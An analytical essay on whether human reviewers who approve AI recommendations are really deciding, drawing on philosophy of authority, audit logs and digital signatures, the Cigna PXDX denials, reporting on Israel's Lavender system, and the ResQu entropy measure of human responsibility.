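Philosophers have discussed deference mostly in connection with governments, which also ask people to act on a judgment other than their own. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is roughly that an authority is legitimate if people would comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Nadia already has a duty to pay claimants who qualify and refuse those who don't. She gets this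 right 98% of the time by following the software and 95% of the time on her own.

On this theory, an authority's directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose Nadia did read all 1,000 files, and that her mistakes were independent of the software's. She would disagree with it 68 times. In 49 of those cases she would be wrong, because she misjudges 5% of the 980 claims that the software gets right. In the other 19 she would catch a real error. If she overrode the software every time they disagreed, the office would make 50 mistakes instead of 20.

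This shows that she shouldn't act on her own judgment alone, but it doesn't show that she should leave the files closed. If she passed the 68 disagreements to a colleague with time to investigate each one fully, only one error would remain, in a claim that she and the software had both misjudged. Some disagreements are also easier to settle than others. If the software refuses a claimant for earning £90,000 last month and the payslip shows £900.00, Nadia doesn't have to be the better judge overall to know which figure is right.

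Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an airline rule with this kind of exception. Pilots defer by default to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they may overrule it in certain situations, such as when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding their own system. Pilots who follow the system under that rule know why they are deferring and when the reason no longer applies.

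Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the benefit of following someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving them authority. A man might invest more wisely if he did whatever his sister told him, but that wouldn't entitle her to give him orders. The objection matters less for software, because Nadia only needs a reason to believe its answer, and nobody has to think it is entitled to her obedience.

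The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's idea from action to belief in a way that suits Nadia better. In her initial cases, a person trusts someone else's way of forming beliefs about a subject more than her own, and Zagzebski thinks the conscientious thing is then to defer. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that these cases don't involve an expert telling anybody anything. Nadia likewise compared two ways of forming a belief about a claim and found that hers was worse.

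It is less clear that Nadia has to stop thinking about the claimant. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs reasons that exclude other reasons. Nadia could give the software's answer the great weight its record deserves and still consider everything else. She would approve nearly all the same recommendations but would notice the payslip.

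The service conception also applies only where getting the right result matters more than deciding for oneself. Being better than most people at picking spouses would not give a matchmaker authority over whom those people marry. Nadia has no such personal stake in deciding other people's claims, though the claimants may have a stake in having a person decide them.

### Deciding to rely and deciding a claim

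Even if Nadia is right to rely on the software, we still need to ask what she decided. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the person who tosses a coin has to answer for the result. Suppose the officer with one hardship payment left tosses a coin between the two families, and the first family wins. She decided to leave the choice to chance, but she did not decide that the first family should get the money. If the other family asks why they lost, she can only tell them how the coin landed.

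Nadia's method is much better than tossing a coin, because the software's answers depend on the claimants' circumstances. But her contribution is similar to that of someone who tosses a coin. She has chosen a rule, "approve what the software recommends", and the software supplies the answer in each case. She may have adopted the rule before some of these people had applied. Her reason for it is that the software made eight mistakes in 400 old claims and she made 20, which has nothing to do with any particular claimant.

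People who follow good advice can still be making a decision. A patient who has an operation because her surgeon recommends it has surely decided to have it. She can add to the surgeon's opinion by weighing the pain and the risk against what she wants to do with her life, and she might refuse even if she thought the surgeon was right about the medicine. Nadia adds nothing like this when she accepts the software's answer to the whole claim.

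It would be different if she relied on the software only to work out a claimant's income, and then judged for herself whether the claimant had made "reasonable efforts" to find work. She would be like a doctor who trusts a blood test without repeating the chemistry and then chooses a treatment. People can defer about many of the facts behind a decision and still make it themselves. If they defer about the result, their decision is to rely on somebody or something else.

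Babushkina (2025) distinguishes decisions from actions in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. A decision is a choice between alternatives that the person can still revise, for instance in light of new evidence, while an action has already changed the world. Babushkina argues that people who use AI in their decisions are obliged to evaluate their reasons for acting on its output. Nadia evaluated her reasons once, when she chose her rule, and her 1,000 clicks are actions that carry out that rule.

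### When somebody else chose to rely

Tom hasn't decided any claims, but whether he had good reason to follow his manager's instruction depends partly on why she chose the software. If she tested it as carefully as Nadia did, she decided to rely on it and Tom decided to follow a reasonable instruction. The service conception may even justify his obedience, since she knows more about the software than he does. If she bought it because a brochure promised 98% accuracy, nobody in the office had good evidence for relying on it.

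He may still have been at fault for not checking the system himself, as a pilot should check a cockpit. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that when the operator is not to blame, responsibility may lie with people further up the chain. Babushkina is stricter, and points out that an AI user remains free and can get the relevant information, unlike someone with a gun to their head. That is true of Tom only if his manager lets him see the software's record and doesn't punish him for overriding it.

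Some professionals have much less freedom than this. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or being prosecuted. A doctor who knows that the pills were for the patient's dog has a good medical reason to depart from the advice but a strong personal reason to follow it, so following it is poor evidence that the doctor agrees with it.

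Buijsman and colleagues divide a decision-maker's autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgments in one's field, and authenticity, which requires that those judgments rest on one's own values. This kind of pressure can defeat both, since the doctor may know what the patient needs, care about it, and still do something else. They add that not every loss of autonomy is bad. A programmer who can no longer write code without an AI assistant may not mind if the code is better with it. But Tom's employer can't say that he judges the claims if it has told him not to.

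### Who chose what counts

A reviewer can read every file carefully and still miss the most important question. Suppose the supplier had to turn "reasonable efforts to find work" into something a computer could measure, and chose ten applications a month through an official website. An officer checks only whether the count in each file is accurate, corrects it when it is wrong and approves the rest. A claimant who took her CV to 30 shops in person is refused, even though nobody judged whether her efforts were reasonable.

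This is the main concern of *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026). The paper's example is a recruiter who reviews a shortlist ranked by software that a firm set up to predict "high performers". She can override the ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who approved each choice. But she never considered what should count as high performance, and neither did anyone else who could answer for using that definition to fill this job.

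Walton uses the term *attributive gap* for the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. In an *answerability gap*, many people may be connected to the outcome, but none exercised judgment over the "evaluative frame", meaning the ends the system serves and the standards for a good output. Tracing the outcome to the recruiter closes the attributive gap but not the answerability gap.

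A defender of meaningful human control could reply that software with a bad definition of merit doesn't track the relevant reasons. Walton grants this, but argues that a frame can be right without anyone having judged it. For example, helpdesk software might rank tickets by a definition of escalation that everybody would accept, but an operator who works down the list still hasn't decided what should come first.

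Nobody works out all their standards from scratch, but Walton argues that people can meet this demand by adopting standards that others have set. A physician who uses AI to draft her clinical notes follows rules for medical records that her profession deliberated about and that she accepted when she joined it. She then checks each draft against the consultation before she signs. A firm doesn't adopt a definition of merit by buying software that contains it, because buying a tool doesn't involve considering the values built into it. By this test, the benefits office's income limit has an author, because legislators set it and the office knowingly applies it. The rule about ten applications has an author only if somebody considered whether it was a fair reading of the law.

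For Walton, authorship requires judgment about the system's ends, its standards, the checking of its outputs, their acceptance, and the final form that somebody stands behind. The last three must happen again for every decision. A recruiter like Nadia, who says she has considered the matter and trusts the system, is answerable for her trust but hasn't authored the frame. Yet Walton also writes that someone far from the moment of action can be answerable if she authored the ends and standards beforehand. These positions are hard to reconcile, except perhaps because authorship comes in degrees, as the paper allows.

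Walton is an independent researcher who archived the paper without peer review. He discloses that he used AI models to help draft it and that he founded a company selling AI systems to small businesses. Readers can still test the distinction between approving a result and judging the standard behind it on their own examples, so it doesn't depend on his background or on how the paper was produced. The paper's further claim, that blame predictably falls on the most junior person, deserves more caution because it is about how organisations behave, and its support is mostly the imaginary recruiter and Elish's idea of a crumple zone.

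A reviewer may also adopt the software's way of framing a case without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about social media with help from a language model that was biased for or against it. When the researchers asked participants for their own opinions afterwards, their answers leaned towards the model's bias. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. After years of counting applications, an officer might sincerely believe that nine in a month is not a reasonable effort, and it would be difficult to know whether that was her own view.

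### What would make reliance responsive to reasons

Ruth never made a choice like Nadia's, but a habit can also be reasonable. *Against Deference to Authority* proposes justified habits of obedience as an alternative to Raz's exclusionary reasons. An experienced driver stops at red lights without deliberating, but would still drive through one to let an ambulance pass. While Ruth was reading the files, her growing trust in the software had some basis. Once she stopped reading them, finding no errors was no longer evidence for trusting it, because she had no way to find any.

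Walton compares this kind of drift to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, a component had performed outside its tested limits and come back intact, and each return seemed to confirm that the limits were safe to cross. Ruth did not decide the claims, and she probably never decided to rely on the software, but she can answer for her failure to read. Babushkina, following the philosopher F. H. Bradley, holds that people are to blame for bad habits because they could revise them.

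Nadia could be misled too if she never repeats her test. Her 400 old claims may come from a time when fewer people had irregular earnings, so the software's record on them could be as misleading as the record of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Her reliance on the software responds to reasons only if something would make her stop relying on it when that is no longer justified.

She could investigate 50 randomly chosen claims each month and stop relying on the software if she found four or more errors. If the software was still wrong 2% of the time, she would get a false alarm in fewer than one month in 50. If its error rate jumped to 10%, she would have about a three-in-four chance of noticing in any given month. But if it rose only to 5%, making the software no better than she is, the chance would be about one in four. A larger sample would help, but checking it would use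 up some of the time she saves by deferring.

Nadia also shouldn't compare the software only with herself. Buijsman and colleagues report that financial professionals said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. If Nadia's own error rate rose from 5% to 8% for lack of practice, the software could get much worse and still make fewer errors than she does. By Raz's test, her deference would then be justified partly because deferring had made her worse at the job. A fixed limit on the software's error rate would avoid this.

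Monthly samples make her reliance responsive to facts about the software, but not to facts about each claimant. To respond to those, she needs some sign that a particular recommendation may be wrong. A radiologist can see when a patient in an MRI scanner isn't holding their breath, and pauses the scan. Buijsman and colleagues point out that users of AI usually get no such signal, so they can't tell when to trust the output. They recommend warnings, for instance when a case is unlike the system's training data, or when information the system doesn't use points to a different answer. They expect these warnings to help, but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking.

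Suppose such warnings picked out 60 of the 1,000 claims, including 12 of the 20 errors, and that Nadia read those 60 files and judged them correctly. She would have decided those claims. Her approval of the software's answers on the other 940 would depend a little on the claimants' circumstances, since unusual ones could have set off a warning. If the warnings caught nearly every error, the case that she had decided all 1,000 would be stronger, because her process would rarely miss a good reason to reject the software's answer. That case is weak when eight errors still get through. If one of the eight was a wrongful refusal and the claimant asked Nadia why she had turned him down, she could explain only why she had trusted the software.

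## What a system log can and cannot show

An investigator who asked for the month's records on Nadia, Tom and Ruth would get 1,000 approvals for each person, all with a user ID and a time. The entries would not show that Nadia had tested the software, that Tom was following an instruction or that Ruth had stopped reading. Still, the log is usually the first evidence an investigator can get, and some of its fields are more useful than others.

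### What each field supports

The log entry shows that the officer opened a claim at 10:02:10 and approved a refusal 41 seconds later. Her user ID is good evidence that she was the one who clicked, unless people in the office leave their screens unlocked or somebody has written a script that clicks "approve" for them.

The two times set an upper limit on how long she could have looked at the claim in that sitting, but not a lower one. Averages give even less information. An average of 41 seconds over 1,000 claims could mean 41 seconds on each, or ten seconds on 950 and ten and a half minutes on the other 50. An officer who recognises easy claims quickly might produce the uneven pattern, but so might one who reads only the files she expects her manager to check.

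Some systems also record which documents a user opens. If the officer approved a refusal for excess income without opening the payslips, she almost certainly did not check the income, unless a summary screen displayed it. If she did open them, we know only that the software sent them to her screen.

The decision field shows that the refusal took effect, but not the reviewer's reason for it. She may have agreed with it, trusted the software or wanted to finish work for the day. The field is also little use unless the log stores the AI's recommendation separately. The NZ Herald cites a former senior Israeli officer who recalled that intelligence reports to the military's leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI, so nobody could use such records to count overrides.

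### What a signature proves

An *electronic signature* may be just a click that adds someone's name to a letter, though people tend to give a signature more weight than a click. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic way to check whether a record has changed. The software condenses the record into a short string, called a hash, and uses the officer's secret key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with her matching public key can verify the signature. The check would fail if someone later changed "refuse" to "grant" or altered one digit of the time.

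A valid digital signature shows that someone used the reviewer's key on exactly this record and that nobody has changed the record since. If she alone controls the key, she can't plausibly deny having signed. But the signature would be equally valid whether she had studied the claim for an hour or never opened it, and software can sign 50 records after a single click. The signature also doesn't prove what was on her screen, because the key signs whatever data the software passes to it.

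A signature is better evidence of who is answerable for refusing a claim than of who judged it. Whoever signs the refusal is committed to it and may have to answer for it, much as people usually have to honour a contract they signed without reading.

A legal commentary on the website Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control": the stated rule that a person will review each output, the working arrangements that make a real review possible, and the evidence that a review took place. According to the commentary, an approval record may omit what information the reviewer had, whether she evaluated it independently and why she accepted the recommendation.

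### Why different reviewers can leave the same log

Software could fill some of these gaps, for instance by recording the whole screen. The main difficulty would remain, because whether an officer decided a claim depends partly on what she would have done with a different file, and the log records only what she did with the file she had. Two officers can leave identical logs even if they would have acted differently on other files, so the logs can't show which of them decided.

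In the notation statisticians use for this kind of problem, each claim *i* has a pair of values, Yᵢ(right) for what the officer would do if the recommendation were right and Yᵢ(wrong) for what she would do if it were wrong. A faultless officer has the pair (approve, reject) for every claim, and a rubber-stamper has (approve, approve). We observe only one half of each pair, because each recommendation is either right or wrong.

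Medical researchers face the same problem because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe how that patient would have done otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The benefits office is in a worse position than a drug trial because its log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong, while a trial at least records who took the drug.

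The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels. Questions of *association* are about which things tend to occur together, such as how often the officer approves. Questions of *intervention* are about what would happen if someone changed something, such as how many errors the officer would catch if they were deliberately added to her files. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether she would have rejected the refusal she approved at 10:02:51 if the payslip had shown a lower income. Answers at one level don't generally settle questions at a higher one. Pearl's method for answering the counterfactual question requires a model of how the officer reaches her decisions. It uses what she did to fill in the unknown parts of the model, then changes the payslip and works out the result.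 A log can supply facts for such a model, but it doesn't contain the model itself.

If the software makes no errors in a month, an officer who reads all 1,000 files and judges each one correctly will approve every recommendation. An officer who approves everything without reading it will produce the same total, so the total is not evidence of whether the officer read the files.

If the reviewer is very good but not perfect, the totals make her look slightly more like a rubber-stamper. Real reviewers sometimes wrongly reject a correct recommendation. Someone who did this twice in every 980 claims would get through 1,000 correct recommendations without a false rejection in only about one month in eight, whereas a rubber-stamper would do so every month.

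### Officers A and B

Overrides do not prove that somebody read the files. In the standard month, the software makes 20 errors. Officer A, who reads the files, overrides 18 of them, nine wrong grants and nine wrong refusals. She also mistakenly overrides two correct recommendations, one grant and one refusal.

Officer B reads none of the files, but she has heard that her managers worry about people who never disagree with the software. On each of the month's 20 working days she rejects one recommendation, alternating between a grant and a refusal. Her choices have nothing to do with the files, so she would miss every error in about two months out of three. Suppose this is one of those months.

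| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 980 | 980 |
| Recommended grants overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Recommended refusals overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Claims granted in the end | 500 | 500 |
| Software errors corrected | 18 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 40 |

The totals down to "claims granted" come from the log and are the same for A and B. Calculating the other rows requires knowing the correct answers. Any score based only on the matching totals, including the entropy measures in the next section, must rate A and B equally. B also makes twice as many mistakes as she would have by approving everything, so an office that rewarded overrides whether or not they were correct could easily make its decisions worse.

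The individual entries differ because A and B overrode different claims. An investigator could pull the files for the 20 claims each officer overrode and work out the right answers, which is far less work than re-examining 1,000 claims. She would find that A was right 18 times and B never. This would be strong evidence that A had read at least those 18 files.

It would not reveal what either officer had missed, and errors among the approvals are harder to find. A random sample of 50 approvals would contain at least one error about 65% of the time for B and about 10% of the time for A. An investigator who found no errors in such a sample would have only weak evidence in A's favour.

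### Why logs refute more easily than they confirm

To judge a claim, the officer has to be at work, see the relevant documents and have time to take them in. A log can show that she lacked one of these. If 50 claims were approved under her ID while she was on a flight without internet, she did not judge them. If she had all three, the log cannot show whether she judged the claim.

Totals can refute a claim of judgment too. Suppose earlier audits put the software's error rate at 2%, though nobody knows which of this month's recommendations were wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 1,000 recommendations were right is less than two in a billion. An officer who approved every one almost certainly let errors through. Even if she caught only a quarter of errors, she would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the month without an override. Her employer can't credibly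 maintain that she was checking each claim effectively. (Nadia needn't be embarrassed by this, since she never said that she had read the files.)

Short times need more care, because the log records only when an officer clicked. An officer might read 50 files on paper in the morning and enter all 50 decisions in ten seconds after lunch. Some claims also need very little reading, for instance if the only payslip shows an income ten times the limit. Before concluding anything from a short time, an investigator has to know how people did the work and how much reading it required.

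Timing becomes less informative once reviewers know that somebody checks it. If the office demanded 60 seconds on each claim, B could open the payslips and wait without reading them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, notes that reviews after an operation affect how operators expect to be appraised. It recommends asking whether traceability rules support human judgment or "merely demonstrate control on paper".

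### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a program called PXDX, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, the program sent the claim to a doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

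The records make it very unlikely that the doctors read the files beforehand and clicked later. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent eight hours every weekday on these claims, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, including any reading.

Evidence besides the 1.2 seconds also suggests that doctors did not judge each claim individually. Former Cigna doctors described signing denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system at Cigna, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

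If the doctors didn't decide these claims, whoever wrote the list seems to have come closest to doing so. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Its officials estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they went ahead. As reported, the estimate doesn't appear to account for doctors who might look at a file and decide to pay.

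Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it is "incorrect" that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and don't prevent anyone from getting care. Muney defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

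Those last two replies are about whether the system was fair, and could be true even if no doctor ever opened a file. Cigna's denial does address the question, and records of doctors opening files would have been good evidence for it. In Cigna's favour, the reporting does not establish how many of the claims that went through PXDX were paid automatically and how many went to doctors for denial, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a doctor disagreed with the program.

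There is also little independent evidence of how many denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. This was one error, but a lack of similar cases would be weak evidence that errors were rare, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

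After the report appeared, a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents, and two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. In July 2023 patients sued. Their complaint, quoted by the blog Crooks and Liars (2023), calls PXDX an "improper scheme" to deny payments automatically. One plaintiff had needed an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer.

### Gaza: the reported 20 seconds

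The best-known figure about AI in warfare, about 20 seconds to check each target, sounds similar but has much weaker support. It comes from one of the six Israeli intelligence officers who were the sources for Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The article reported that Lavender, an Israeli military program, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the sources, in the first weeks of the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, although it knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The officer who gave the 20-second figure said that they normally used that time just to make sure the target was male before authorising a bombing.

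If this is accurate, the officer was not quite rubber-stamping the recommendations, and would presumably have stopped if the target had been a woman. But a man with no connection to any armed group would have passed the check. A reviewer can respond to one reason for rejecting a recommendation and still ignore the reasons that matter most.

The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own habits, not from a log. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that nobody can fully assess such reports unless the military gives access to its systems. The error rate is also unverified.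 *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that it comes from the sources' account of an internal assessment and that no outsider has audited it.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. A longer IDF statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the required procedure. An analyst must examine any suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike. The procedure also requires a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each attack.

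*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compares the two accounts and finds that they partly agree. Both describe software that helps with a first look at the data, but they differ over how much analysis followed. The IDF's replies mostly describe what analysts must do. In the Mondaq commentary's terms, this is a stated control, and it doesn't refute testimony about what analysts did. But if the procedure has several stages, a 20-second check at one doesn't prove that nobody judged the target at another. Access logs from those weeks could settle part of the dispute by showing whether analysts opened the underlying intelligence, but neither the IDF's replies nor the reports cite any.

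Later findings have added to the doubts but do not establish what individual officers did. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations, so an analyst who looked only at a tool's output could have missed its errors. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, described a debate among senior officers over whether AI recommendations were getting enough scrutiny. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis, which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

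A dispute in 2026 concerned the number of targets a system had identified. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata u Gazi* describes a presentation in London by an executive of Elbit, an Israeli arms company. The executive credited the company's Tzayad system with 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets" between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day, and said that a human made the final decision on every attack. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, replied that it is difficult to process even 50 targets a day well. Elbit then said that the figure measured overall system activity, not actual targets. If that is right, dividing the available time by 850,000 would not show how long a human had for each decision. An argument based on the volume of targets therefore depends on knowing what the system counted.

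Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the broader accusation that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Whether or not this is true of Gaza, the Cigna documents show how a log can create such an impression. They contain hundreds of thousands of denials under doctors' names, but Cigna seems to have done most of the deciding when it drew up its list.

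### Inferring dispositions from behaviour

The argument from counterfactuals may seem to rule out judgements we make all the time. We judge from people's behaviour that a colleague is honest or a surgeon careful, though we never observe what they would have done in other circumstances. If we can infer a disposition from behaviour, we should also be able to infer it from a record of that behaviour.

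We can learn about a reviewer from a log of her decisions only if it includes some cases with good reason to reject the recommendation and some without, and if we know which are which from a source other than the reviewer or the software. Similarly, if a smoke alarm has been silent for a year in a house without smoke, we have learned very little about whether it works. We learn more when somebody burns the toast, but only if we know that there was smoke.

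The standard month includes both right and wrong recommendations, and an audit could establish which were which. Officer A overrode 90% of the wrong recommendations and 0.2% of the right ones, while Officer B overrode none of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Someone who chose 20 claims to override arbitrarily would catch three or more wrong recommendations in fewer than one month in 100, so even an officer much less careful than A would stand out.

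The investigator also has to ask which reasons varied. Suppose officer C never opens a file but rejects every recommendation that the software labels "low confidence". If there were 20 of these and 18 were wrong, her results could be identical to A's, even though she responds only to the label and not to anything about the claimant. To tell her apart from A, the investigator could look at errors that had no label, or check whether C opened the payslips. The pages-opened field proves little by itself, but here it would rule out one of the two explanations.

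Knowing how an officer tends to work may still not settle who decided a particular claim. Suppose Maya reads every other file properly and approves the rest unread, while Joan skims every file and notices about half of the errors. Both would catch about half of the errors in an experiment. But Maya decided only half of her claims, and her 50% success rate doesn't show which ones, though records of the files she opened could.

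The inference also assumes that the officer worked the same way throughout. If she reads carefully until four o'clock and then rushes through the remaining cases, good results from her mornings are no evidence about a refusal at 4:50. Ordinary timestamps may show a sudden change in her pace.

### Records that would supply more

The most useful addition to the log would be the correct answers for at least some claims. Appeals provide a few, but they are a biased sample because people who wrongly receive benefits rarely appeal, and many who wrongly lose them give up. An office could instead investigate a random sample of claims each month and store the results next to the reviewer's decisions. If the real claims contain too few errors, it can plant cases with known answers.

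An office could also ask the officer for her own answer before it displays the recommendation. This would help even in the month when every recommendation was correct. Half of them were grants and half were refusals, so someone who guessed without reading the files would match the software about half the time. An officer who matched it on 50 claims without seeing its recommendations must have responded to something in the files. But this would prove only that she can judge claims when she has to. She might still stop reading the files once the recommendations reappeared.

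Some actions are hard to take without having read the file. Suppose the log contains a message from the officer to a claimant: "Your payslip for March is missing. Were you working that month?" She has evidently noticed the gap. A corrected figure or a call to an employer would be similar evidence. Unlike a good monthly score, such evidence concerns this particular claimant. Written reasons might also provide it, though people can write reasons they didn't rely on. An office that wants to keep such evidence should also store what the screen displayed at the time and which version of the software produced the recommendation, since both may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

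An accident sometimes provides both the variation and the correct answers. Suppose parliament raises the income limit from £1,000 to £1,200 a month on 1 June, but the supplier doesn't update the software until 15 June. Until then, the software wrongly refuses people who earn between the old limit and the new one. An investigator can identify those claims from their dates and incomes alone. If an officer received 12 of these refusals and rejected 11, but approved nearly all the refusals of people who earned more than £1,200, she was almost certainly comparing incomes with the new limit. If she approved all 12 refusals, either she didn't know the limit had changed or she wasn't checking incomes, even if she had opened every payslip and signed every decision.

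## Measuring how much the human contributed

An employer with 200 benefits officers can't investigate how each one handled every claim, so it will probably want a score for each officer. The simplest score is the override rate, the share of recommendations the officer doesn't follow. A log that stores the recommendations is enough to calculate it.

An override rate means little without the software's error rate. An officer who makes no mistakes would override 2% of recommendations if the software made 20 errors in 1,000, and 10% if it made 100. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed the recommendations of the PSA, a pretrial risk assessment, 70% of the time. They weren't approving everything, but this rate doesn't show whether they had good reasons to disagree. The review also cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found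 that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether a sentencing judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. A judge who departs from it because of an offender's race is responding to the file, but not for a legitimate reason. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing individual cases alongside correction rates.

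### Entropy and the responsibility score

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a more elaborate score, meant to measure how much of a joint system's output is due to the human. The score uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is.

An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so unlikely events carry more. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. Entropy is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

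H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

If an office grants half of its claims, the entropy of its decisions is 1 bit per claim. If it grants 98%, the entropy is only about 0.14 bits per claim, because anyone could guess nearly every result. Each refusal carries 5.64 bits, but only 2% of decisions are refusals, and each grant carries just 0.03 bits.

Let Z be the final decision and Y the machine's classification. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the decision once we know what the machine recommended. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility as the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

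Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The score is 0 if the recommendation always settles the decision, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help anyone to predict the decision.

In the standard month, Officer A overrides ten of the 500 recommended grants and ten of the 500 recommended refusals. She follows each kind of recommendation 98% of the time, so H(Z|Y) is 0.14. She grants half of the claims, so H(Z) is 1 and her score is 0.14. Officer B, who overrides one unread claim a day, has the same score.

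| Officer | Overrides | Resp(Z) | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reads every file and makes no mistakes | 20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Officer A | 20 | 0.14 | 4 |
| Officer B | 20 | 0.14 | 40 |
| Ignores the software and gets 95% of claims right | 68 | 0.36 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | about 500 | 1 | about 500 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 1,000 | 0 | 980 |

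Only the officer who tosses a coin gets the maximum score, although nothing in the files affects her decisions. The officer who reverses every recommendation scores 0 because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. In an office like this one, where half of the recommendations are grants and officers override grants and refusals equally often, the score depends only on the override rate.

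A good reviewer's score also falls when the software improves. If the software made 1 error in 1,000 cases instead of 20, a perfect reviewer would score only about 0.01, and if it made none she would score 0. She would still read the files as carefully and reject any wrong recommendation, so by the philosophical standard she would still be deciding every claim. The score measures her influence on the results, in the sense of how uncertain they remain once the software's answer is known, but not whether she used any judgment.

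In the full version of the formula, Y includes everything the machine took in and worked out, as well as its final recommendation. This version can identify reviewers like officer C, who rejects whatever the software labels "low confidence". She scores 0.14 if Y is only the recommendation and 0 if it includes the label. But a good reviewer can also score 0. Suppose the software has the right payslip figures but misapplies the rules in 20 cases. A faultless officer working from the same payslips would correct all 20 errors and still score 0, because someone who had the software's data and knew the rules could predict all her decisions. Calculating this version also requires the labels and input data, which a standard log doesn't include.

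Douer and Meyer set out to measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. They intended the model for comparing designs and policies, and they call it an initial step. It assumes that the person and the machine behave in a stable way over time, and it leaves out the time a decision takes. They advise caution with the numbers when these assumptions fail.

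They go further and suggest that the score can show how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. Even if this is right, influence would be necessary for meaningful control but not sufficient, since the coin-tosser has plenty of it. The perfect reviewer of perfect software is also a reason to doubt that a person needs a score above 0 to have decided. The score is more useful as a warning to an employer who relies on officers to catch errors. Officers with scores near 0 are changing very few results, whatever the explanation.

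### When the machine is better than the person

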